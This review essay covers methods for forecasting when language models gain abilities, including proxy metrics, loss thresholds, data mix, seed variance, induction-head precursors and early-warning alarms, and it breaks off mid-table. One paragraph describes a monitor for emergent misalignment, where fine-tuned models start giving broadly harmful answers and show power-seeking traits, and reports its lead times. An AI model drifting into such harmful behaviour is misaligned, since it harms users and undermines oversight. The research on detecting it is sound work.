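Researchers can learn something about a model's ability without having it produce an answer. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, they give a candidate model a solution written by an expert, who can be a person or another model, and record the model's predictions at each token. They use ten measures, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely. They average each measure in eight ways, for instance by giving rare tokens more weight, which makes 80 proxy metrics. They can compute all 80 from one pass through the text.

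Most of the results are rankings of models. The researchers tested 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They learned a combination of the metrics from four benchmarks and used it to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true results was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. A single metric chosen in the same way reached 0.54, and no one metric was best everywhere. A forecaster therefore needs some benchmarks on which the models' scores are already known.

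The metrics also ranked 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model would perform after training on each. The best metric ordered more than 85% of pairs of collections correctly, using tiny models with about one hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute to match that accuracy.

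In one experiment, researchers used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, to predict its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Their average error over ten multiple-choice tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Their forecast was off by 0.1 points on MMLU but by 6.9 on OpenBookQA, where the forecast from compute was almost exact.

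This is weaker evidence about emergent abilities than the results on Delphi, because it follows one model through training instead of comparing models of different sizes. It also covers only multiple-choice tests, not agents. On the six harder benchmarks, the researchers extended the curves of the proxy metrics to later checkpoints but did not turn them into forecasts of accuracy.

### Someone has to name the task

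Each of these methods requires a specific task and a way to score it. Snell and colleagues need training examples, truncation and masking need worked solutions, and the proxy metrics need an expert's text. Yu and colleagues need a stronger model that has already succeeded at the task. A developer could use these methods to look for a dangerous ability on its list, but it would first have to collect or write examples of somebody using that ability.

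Those examples become harder to find as models improve. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, *Hinted Scaling Laws* used solutions written by frontier models, keeping only those that reached the right answer. The paper predicts that it will get harder to build benchmarks that have verified, readable solutions and that the best models haven't already mastered. A company training the strongest model has no stronger model to supply solutions, so people would have to write them for any task that no existing model can do. They could do this only for abilities that someone has already identified.

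## What decides whether an ability appears: data, component skills and chance

A developer can extrapolate from hinted or fine-tuned models without knowing why an ability appears. A regulator who wants to classify whole families of systems needs to know why, because the classification has to cover tasks nobody has named and training methods nobody has tried. Researchers have proposed that whether an ability appears could depend on the model's loss, the text it was trained on, the simpler skills it already has, and chance.

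Some of the evidence comes from observing models that others trained, and some from experiments in which researchers changed one factor and trained again. A pattern found by observation may hold only for the training recipes used for those models. If experiments show that adding a factor produces an ability and removing it prevents the ability, a forecaster has better reason to expect the same effect in the next model.

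### A threshold in the loss

Pretraining loss is an obvious candidate, since it combines the effects of model size and training data in one number. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokenizer and architecture. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. The researchers then compared each model's loss with its scores on 12 tasks.

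Models of different sizes scored about the same when they had the same loss, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one trained for less time. On eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four (MMLU, the GSM8K maths problems, and two similar Chinese tests), all three main models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

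The scoring rule does not explain the flat stretch. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability of the right answer also began to rise only at the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved earlier, but no further than 0.75. A model gets 0.75 on a four-option question by giving each option a 25% probability, so these models had probably just become less confident in their guesses.

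Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a lower pretraining loss have it and models with a higher loss do not. This helps explain why the same ability can appear at very different model sizes. If loss follows the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and an ability requires a loss of 2.2, a model trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 8.9 billion parameters to reach it. A model trained on 300 billion tokens needs about 2.5 billion parameters, and one trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 billion.

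Du and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training text, but they could not set the loss directly, and they never changed the kind of text. As they acknowledge, losses on different text are not directly comparable, so the loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to their own training setup. The OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues studied had lower thresholds, which differed between MMLU and GSM8K.

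All 28 smaller models scored close to chance on the four tasks, so their results could not be used to predict the threshold of 2.2. The same problem arises with other abilities that start flat. Du and colleagues add that larger models may have no further thresholds to cross.

### The same loss from different text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that changing the training text had a large effect on the relation between a model's loss on general text and its performance on tasks. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and some from models of about 420 million parameters that they trained themselves, and compared models that differed in one part of the training recipe. Model size, optimiser settings and context length (how much text a model reads at once) had almost no effect. The tokenizer and the architecture had little effect,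 even when the researchers replaced Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention.

The pattern is clear in four of their models, each of which had read about 8 billion tokens:

| Architecture | Training text | Average loss on general text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on HellaSwag answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
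| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, is far better at predicting the answers to MMLU's exam questions. The one trained on the more general C4 is slightly better at HellaSwag's everyday scenes. A loss threshold for MMLU found in one of these model families would be useless for the other.

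Lourie and colleagues call this pattern perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it to compare model designs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on right answers, not accuracy. Accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so their measurements do not establish that the models have equal abilities. Their Mamba models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although the loss on its right answers followed the fitted law.

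Pretraining loss seems to be a less reliable predictor of ability in at least one kind of architecture, the mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many subnetworks, so a developer can add parameters without adding much computation per token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that adding parameters this way lowered the pretraining loss, but beyond a certain size the models got worse at maths problems, when a forecaster relying on loss would have predicted an improvement.

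A model may also fail to learn a topic at all if too small a share of its training text covers it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and the researchers tested whether models could complete these facts exactly. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but got about 80% of the facts right when the share was 40%. Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, a 70-million-parameter model still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The jump remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

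Enlarging the model while keeping the share of biographies fixed produced the same kind of jump. Gu and colleagues explain both jumps by competition for a model's limited capacity. Suppose that each unit of capacity used for biographies lowers the average loss by 3 points. The first unit used for web text lowers it by 10 points, and later units by 8, 5, 4 and 2, because the most useful patterns come first. A model with four units reaches the lowest loss by using them all for web text, so it learns no biographies. A fifth unit goes to biographies, where it lowers the loss by 3 points instead of 2. If the share of biographies doubles, each unit used for them lowers the loss by about 6 points, and a model with only three units starts to learn them.

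This account makes the jump predictable in principle. As models grow, the share at which they start to learn the biographies should fall as a power law, and Gu and colleagues found this for both the invented biographies and facts from Wikipedia. The theory also suggested that deleting some of the biographies at random, so that each remaining one appeared more often, could help. When they tried this, models memorised more biographies in total.

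Models showed similar jumps when the researchers mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line, so the effect isn't limited to memorising facts. A small model may therefore score zero only because the subject was so rare in the training text that the model's limited capacity went to other material. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may show little or nothing about what a larger one will learn from the same text.

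### Skills built from other skills

Turning "run" into "RUNNING" takes two simpler skills, forming the "-ing" form and putting it in capitals. If models always learn the component skills first, a developer could test for those skills to get early warning that the combined ability may appear.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such an order in ten public models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They assembled 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. They tested about 20 checkpoints of each model and counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed 80%.

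Different models learned the tasks in a similar order. Copying came first, then changing the case of letters, then forming plurals and verb endings, then translation. Across all 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between their orders averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts. They learned it before one part in 19 cases and before both in 3.

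The agreement depends on using a fixed pass mark. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50. They blame the relative measure, because a weak model can reach 80% of a poor best score without being able to do the task. That objection is fair, but a forecaster can expect a common order only if the forecaster defines having an ability as reaching a fixed score.

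Liu and colleagues only observed the models and did not remove a simple skill to see whether the composite one would fail to appear. Skills might appear in a common order partly because most web text contains the same things in similar proportions, although two of the models in the study learned from very different mixtures of data.

They also reconstructed the learning curves of 26 composite tasks without using the scores on those tasks. They combined the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to those with similar internal representations in the model. The average fit was good, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. However, the method needs the other tasks' scores from the same point in training, and it takes each representation from prompts that the model answered correctly. It can therefore be used to fill in a missing curve, but not to predict success on a task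 that the model still fails.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested, in a toy problem, whether small networks could learn a composite task without also training on its component tasks. The networks received strings of bits and had to work out whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. Each of four simple tasks used four bits, and the composite task used all 16. Of 40 networks trained on both the simple and composite tasks, 27 learned the composite one, compared with none of 40 trained on the composite task alone, even after 2 billion examples. A likely reason is that a network can work out the four small answers in one layer and combine them in the next, which is much easier than learning a rule for 16 bits at once.

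Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how strong the effect is in realistic settings. But their result is the clearest evidence that missing component skills can keep a network from learning a task that combines them.

Even if the parts arrive gradually, the whole may appear abruptly. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating models, gives a simple model of how. Suppose that at every step of training a network has a fixed chance p of acquiring each simple skill it still lacks, and that it can do the composite task once it has all n of them. After t steps, the chance that it has any one skill is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the chance that it has them all is

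P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.1, a task that needs ten skills lags far behind a task that needs one:

| Training steps | Task needing one skill | Task needing ten skills |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 27% |
| 30 | 96% | 65% |
| 40 | 99% | 86% |

After ten steps, a typical network has six or seven of the ten skills, but almost never all ten. The curve resembles the one for exact-match scoring, where every token has to be right. Here, though, the network lacks a skill, and partial credit would reveal its progress only if someone knew the component skills and tested each one separately.

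The formula assumes that a model acquires the skills independently and then combines them without further training. It also rules out learning the whole before its parts, which happened in 22 of the 76 cases in the study by Liu and colleagues, at least as their tests measured it. Other theories treat skills or concepts as points in a network and predict sudden improvement when enough links connect them. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) takes this approach, as does *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), which used it to predict when transformers trained on an artificial language would improve. Nobody has a list of the rules a model has to learn for ordinary text, as experimenters do for an artificial language.

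### The same recipe, different outcomes

Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't tell how much the result depends on chance. Zhao and colleagues trained many small transformers of each size, changing only the random seed. They used 250 seeds per size for a counting task and 200 per size for addition. They trained the counting models on sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested whether they could produce sequences of 60. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on adding 40-digit numbers.

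At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could solve the longer problems and one that mostly failed at them. Someone who trained only one model of each size might therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. To check whether exact-match scoring had created the groups, the researchers also used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the right answer. The addition models still formed two groups on this measure.

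Model size did matter. For addition, highly successful models appeared abruptly once the network had three layers or, in a six-layer network, two attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) per layer. Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Above it, the share of successful models and their average score grew gradually. The typical model succeeded only at a size well above the minimum, so judging by single runs would have overestimated the minimum.

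On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect at the sequence lengths used in training but failed on longer ones at every width tested. As researchers widened deeper models, the average score fell before rising again because, for a while, fewer models succeeded. The scores of those that did succeed kept improving throughout. The same effect may explain some of the curves that change direction and don't fit ordinary scaling laws.

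To test larger models without paying for hundreds of full training runs, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored close to zero, which is below chance, because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 scored around or above chance. Models with 1.5 billion parameters already scored around or above chance at 10%.

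The ability that appeared was mainly answering in the right format. Similarly, the small models studied by Bhagia and colleagues could recognise an answer's text before they could choose its letter. But the two groups were real, because they remained when the researchers measured loss on the MMLU questions, and a single-peaked distribution would produce such a clear split less than 1 time in 1,000.

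The distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds, by contrast, had one smooth peak. A developer who looked only at loss couldn't have told that some models could answer MMLU questions and others couldn't. Equal loss may therefore mean equal ability on average but not for individual models near a threshold, where forecasters most need the relationship to hold.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models on simple English sentences and tested whether they could turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and an incorrect rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb. Three-layer models followed neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the incorrect rule. The larger models were more consistent,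 but chance still affected which rule they followed.

Replacing the top of a finished model differs from training it again from the start, and the evidence from full training runs covers fewer seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compared ten seeds per model size. All ten models learned to continue a repeated sequence at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at some smaller sizes not all of them did. When they learned it varied by seed, though larger models learned it earlier on average. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when they were trained on the same text in the same order.

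In very large models, chance probably stops mattering for abilities that smaller models already acquire reliably. It can still matter for an ability that is only just within the largest model's reach, because for that ability the largest model is in the same position as the small models in these results.

### A rising average and a jumping typical run

Suppose a developer could train many models of each size on a task where successful models score 90% and failed ones score 5%, and that only the share of successful models changes with size.

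| Model size | Share that succeed | Average score | Typical score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 13.5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 81.5% | 90% |

Models that learn the task score 90% and the rest score 5%, so the average score climbs steadily as the share of successes grows. The more common score jumps from 5% to 90% between sizes 2 and 3 only because the share of successes passes one half there. All the models can learn the task even at size 1, where 10% of them do.

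In practice the developer trains one model of each size. The smallest model to succeed is size 1 in 10% of cases, size 2 in 27%, size 3 in 38% and size 4 in 23%. In the remaining 3%, all four models fail. Four developers with identical recipes could therefore report four different thresholds by chance alone. In about a quarter of such series, one model would succeed at the task and a larger one would fail.

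The share of runs that succeed is a better target for a forecast than the score of any one model, because it changes gradually and a developer can estimate it from small models that take little compute. The smallest models need many runs, however. At size 1, a developer would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters should predict both the probability of success and how well a successful model will perform, but they did not test such a forecast on larger models.

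Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be a probability. At size 3, someone who knew everything about the training recipe except the random seed could predict only a 60% chance that the next model would learn the task. Such a forecast resembles Bedau's statistical law for gliders. A developer that can afford only one large run has to plan for both outcomes, and a regulator would have to decide whether a family of models "has" an ability that 60% of its members acquire.

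### What research must show before emergence can classify systems

Before emergence could serve as a legal test, researchers would have to find a factor that meets all of these conditions:

1. Developers can measure it before they scale a model up. A loss threshold fails here, since nobody knows where it is until a model has crossed it. The share of a subject in the training text and the success rate among small models would pass.
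2. Experiments show that changing the factor changes which abilities appear. Researchers have shown this in language models for the training text. For component skills, they have shown it in toy networks, but have only observed the order of learning in language models.
3. It separates families of models that gain new tasks when developers scale them up from families that do not.
4. It works for recipes that researchers did not use to find it, and it still works after post-training.
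5. Researchers have counted how often it misses a general-purpose family and how often it wrongly flags a narrow one.

No published study appears to have compared general with narrow systems in this way. Research on loss, data, skills and seeds is about when a given model will learn a given task, not whether a family of models will keep gaining tasks. Michaud and colleagues came closest by comparing networks trained on a broad set of tasks with networks trained on one. But they were studying whether broad training helps a network learn a narrow skill, and did not test whether early signs of emergence reveal which networks are general. They also point out that developers can train many specialised systems, such as self-driving cars, on narrow data. Broad training may therefore be necessary for some skills and irrelevant to others.

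Post-training is also largely untested. Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied models straight after conventional pretraining, and Du and colleagues note that training a model to follow instructions can improve its scores on MMLU and GSM8K. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, a larger share of multiple-choice questions in the later training took the half-billion-parameter models from failing almost completely to reliably answering in the right format, with no change in size. Predictions based on a factor that worked for base models could easily be wrong for the products that companies build from them.

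A convincing trial would start with, for example, 20 general and 20 narrow families, classified by a standard other than the factor being tested. Researchers would measure the factor in small versions, publish their predictions, then train and post-train the large versions and count the errors. Even if the test missed none of the 20 general families, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was below 5%, they would need about 60 general families with no misses. Nobody is likely to pay for that many frontier-sized runs, so the trial would have to use smaller models. The researchers would then need separate evidence that its error rates carry over to larger ones.

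## Warning signs inside a model during training

A developer can also forecast within a single training run, by measuring something inside the model at regular intervals and predicting how many steps remain before an ability appears. This method compares earlier and later versions of one model rather than small and large models. It can predict when a particular run will gain the ability, which the training recipe alone does not determine, because models that differ only in their random seed can gain the same ability at different times.

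The measurement is useful only if it changes before the model's behaviour does. An internal structure that forms before the behaviour changes is called a precursor. The best-studied precursor is the one for a very simple ability, continuing a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

### Induction heads

A model might split the name "Dursleys" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys". When the name appears again and the model has just read "urs", it can predict "leys" because that token followed "urs" before. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to pairs of attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. An induction head then looks for an earlier token whose record matches the current token, and makes the model more likely to repeat that earlier token. Here the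 earlier "leys" carries the record "urs", so the induction head finds it. An ordinary model with one layer can't do this, because the second head needs the output of the first.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text. Before it, their loss was less than 0.15 lower on the 500th token than on the 50th. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.4. The change caused a small bump in the overall loss curve.

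Removing the induction heads from small models took away most of the benefit they got from earlier text. Barez and colleagues point out that this test shows only that the trained model needs the heads, not that their formation caused the ability to develop. Changing the architecture gives better evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head combine information about a token with information about the previous one, a step that normally requires a previous-token head. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, and two-layer models learned to do so sooner. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

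The two kinds of head also form in a useful order. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked a language model with 3 million parameters during training. Previous-token heads began to form in one stage and induction heads in the next, after which the model got better at using earlier text.

### Hidden progress in grokking

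In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to succeed on new ones. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied it in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic, sums wrap around as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the model on 30% of the possible sums. It soon got all of those right but failed on the rest until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

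Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart and found that it turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations, using five frequencies. They then measured how well earlier checkpoints would do with only those frequencies kept in their output. This score started to improve after about 1,400 epochs, while accuracy on new sums was still flat. The network built most of the circuit for this method between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers.

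Nanda and colleagues could see this progress only in hindsight, because they had to study the trained network to learn which frequencies to look for. They also could not tell how far the score had to improve before accuracy would jump.

### A forecast for each run

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the previous-token head to predict when a model would start copying repeated patterns. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, on an artificial language in which passages often recurred. The distance between repetitions varied, so a model could not succeed by always looking back the same number of tokens. A model counted as having the ability once its advantage on repeated sequences reached 2 nats (natural-log units of loss) at two consecutive checks. A 2-nat advantage is roughly a sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

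Howe also trained 15 models that could not gain the ability. Ten had two layers but were trained on text without repetition, and five had only one layer.

The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. This happened in all 30 models that could learn to copy and in none of the other 15. The ability to copy appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and models whose alarms went off earlier also tended to learn to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The median gap between the alarm and the ability was 975 steps, about 15% of the training run up to when the ability appeared.

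A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its median lead was only 50 steps, even though Howe had picked its threshold with hindsight. In at least one run it triggered 25 steps late, so it was mostly detecting the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good.

Howe used half of the 30 runs to derive a forecast that the ability would arrive 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The forecast was correct for all 15 remaining runs. The interval is 300 steps wide, whereas arrival times across the 30 runs varied by 1,750 steps.

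For a stricter test, Howe fixed the rule in advance and then trained models under new conditions. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language. Each test also included three models that could not learn to copy, and none set off the alarm.

### When the precursor has another use

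Howe had expected previous-token heads to form even in text without repetition and cause false alarms. They didn't form, because a model could predict the next token in that language well enough from the current one, so tracking the previous token was useful only when text repeated.

Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depended on the previous one, so a previous-token head was useful whether or not anything was repeated. The alarm went off in all 10 runs that could not gain the copying ability, because the head formed as usual but was used for something other than copying.

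Howe's remedy, specified before these runs, was to raise the alarm only if the model had also begun to do slightly better on repeated sequences. The combined rule gave no false alarms in the 10 blocked runs. In 10 runs that could gain the ability, it perfectly ranked the runs by when they gained it, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. The behavioural signal alone briefly gave false alarms in two runs, so it was not reliable by itself either.

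The fixed forecast interval also failed when Howe changed the speed of training. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per step) more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. Across 80 runs, the alarm came a median of 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, so Howe switched to forecasting that the ability would appear at 1.19 times the alarm step, with a range of 1.11 to 1.36 times. In a blind test at a new learning rate, the ability appeared within this range in all five runs.

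The new rule works under more conditions, but it is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts the ability will appear between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original, and not much narrower than the spread of the first 30 runs.

### How to judge an early warning

Lead time is the number of training steps between an alarm and when the ability appears. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability that set off the alarm. A long lead time means little unless the false-alarm rate is low, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time but doesn't show which runs will develop the ability.

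*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (Wang, Ying and Kanamori, 2026) gives figures for this trade-off. Their alarm responds to unusual changes in the probabilities that a small transformer gives to correct answers. They tested it on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught | False alarms | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
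| Loose threshold | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| Rule they chose | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Strict threshold | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

Six of the ten alarms under the chosen rule were false, even though the signal had a high AUROC of about 0.93. An AUROC of 0.93 means that a randomly chosen grokking run has a 93% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen run that doesn't grok. On another set of seeds, the rule caught no grokking runs.

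A monitor can also be accurate but give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models that begin to give harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It measures how far a model's internal activity has moved in directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. But in 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in only 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in 4. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test more thoroughly.

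To measure false alarms, researchers need runs in which the ability never appears. Runs that would have succeeded with more training are poor controls, because an alarm in one of them may just be early. Howe instead blocked the ability by removing the training data or the network layer it requires. In some of these controls, the precursor must also have another reason to form, or researchers will miss the kind of failure Howe found.

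*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) reports a signal that rose before grokking in 26 runs across two tasks. The signal measures how much the result of two training updates depends on their order. At slow learning rates, the warning period made up more than 90% of the time before grokking. However, all 26 runs grokked, so the study didn't measure how often the signal would rise in a run that never does. In separate grokking experiments, Howe found a signal with a lead of 34,200 steps, but it gave false alarms when tested on new blocked runs.

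Alarm thresholds also need testing on new runs. In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026), researchers tried to predict sudden spikes in training loss. They chose thresholds that gave at most 2 false alarms per 10,000 training updates on one set of runs. On a new set, one threshold caught 20 of 23 spikes but gave 2.44 false alarms per 10,000 updates.

By these standards, Howe's combined rule is unusually well tested. It gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

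### From two layers to a frontier model

Howe's forecasts cover one ability in tiny models trained on artificial languages. Howe is the only author, ran the experiments on a single consumer graphics card, and registered the predictions in Howe's own public code repository rather than with a third party.

Howe also checked larger public models. In five Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the previous-token head had formed by about 1 billion training tokens, when the models could barely copy. They could copy well by the next checkpoint, at about 2 billion. The head also formed before copying in two generations of OLMo models. These results support the choice of precursor, but each recipe had only one run, so Howe couldn't test whether the precursor predicts differences between runs.

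The warning may also be short in a large model. Xu (2026) found in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* that OLMo 1B had formed induction heads after 23 billion of its 3,048 billion training tokens. If the alarm again came 84% of the way to that point, it would give less than 4 billion tokens' notice, or about 0.1% of the full run. The circuit also keeps changing after it forms. In the three models Xu studied, the early and final induction circuits shared only about a third of their combined heads, so a monitor that watched a fixed set of heads could lose track of the ability.

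Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry developers. Researchers understood how induction heads work before Howe used them in a forecast, but they have no comparable account of abilities such as finding security flaws in software. Developers also rarely have spare frontier-sized runs to use as blocked controls, and a false-alarm rate measured on small models may not hold for large ones.

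Even a reliable warning would come after training had begun, too late for a regulator who has to classify the planned model before training. A developer could still use it to pause training, test the model more often or tighten security.

For induction heads, part of the forecast is possible before training. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the heads form after about

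N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens, where B is the number of text sequences in each training step and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 46 million tokens. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

The formula predicts the same timing for every run with the same B and C, so it can't predict the differences between seeds that Howe forecast. Model size made no significant difference to the timing, so small models can be used to predict when large ones will gain an ability. This doesn't work for an ability that only larger models gain, because there is no timing from small models to extrapolate from.

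## What developers could and could not foresee about frontier models

Researchers have mostly tested these forecasting methods on small models or on larger existing ones. Frontier companies have a harder problem because their biggest training runs are larger than any they can use as a guide. They seldom publish forecasts before they know the results. OpenAI made a few forecasts for GPT-4 and published them later.

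### The GPT-4 forecasts

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes two predictions. One was of GPT-4's final loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase, which was not in the training data. It used the formula

L(C) = a·C^b + c,

where C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI fitted the formula to models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's early results, and the final loss came out very close.

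The other prediction was of how often GPT-4 would write working programs for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass a problem's tests, and OpenAI assumed that

average of −log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k).

Suppose all the problems are equally hard, and two small models with 0.001% and 0.1% of the large model's compute have pass rates of about 2% and 14%. The negative natural logarithm of the pass rate is then about 4 for the first and 2 for the second, so it halves with every hundredfold increase in compute. For the large model it should be about 0.7, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 49%.

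Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded predictions of its performance on a set of problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

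The formula can't handle a pass rate of zero, because zero has no finite logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model used to fit the formula had solved at least once in many attempts. The resulting forecast covered how reliably GPT-4 would do things that smaller models could already do occasionally, so it could not include an ability they lacked altogether.

GPT-4 reversed a downward trend on a task called hindsight neglect. In a typical question, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The model has to judge whether taking the bet was the right decision, and the correct answer is no. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at such questions as they grew, so anyone extrapolating from them would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still. Instead, it answered almost all of them correctly. Perhaps the mid-sized models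 had learned to judge a bet by its result, and only GPT-4 reliably worked out the odds. OpenAI cited the task as an example of an ability that remained hard to predict.

### Thirteen models and their losses

In November 2026, OpenAI published a much longer record, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which disclosed the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to agree on limits based partly on loss.

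The losses are again for code from OpenAI's codebase. A loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The table takes its losses and abilities from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which lists them from Pachocki's post, and adds these probabilities.

| Pretraining loss | Typical probability of the actual next token | Model or ability |
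|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
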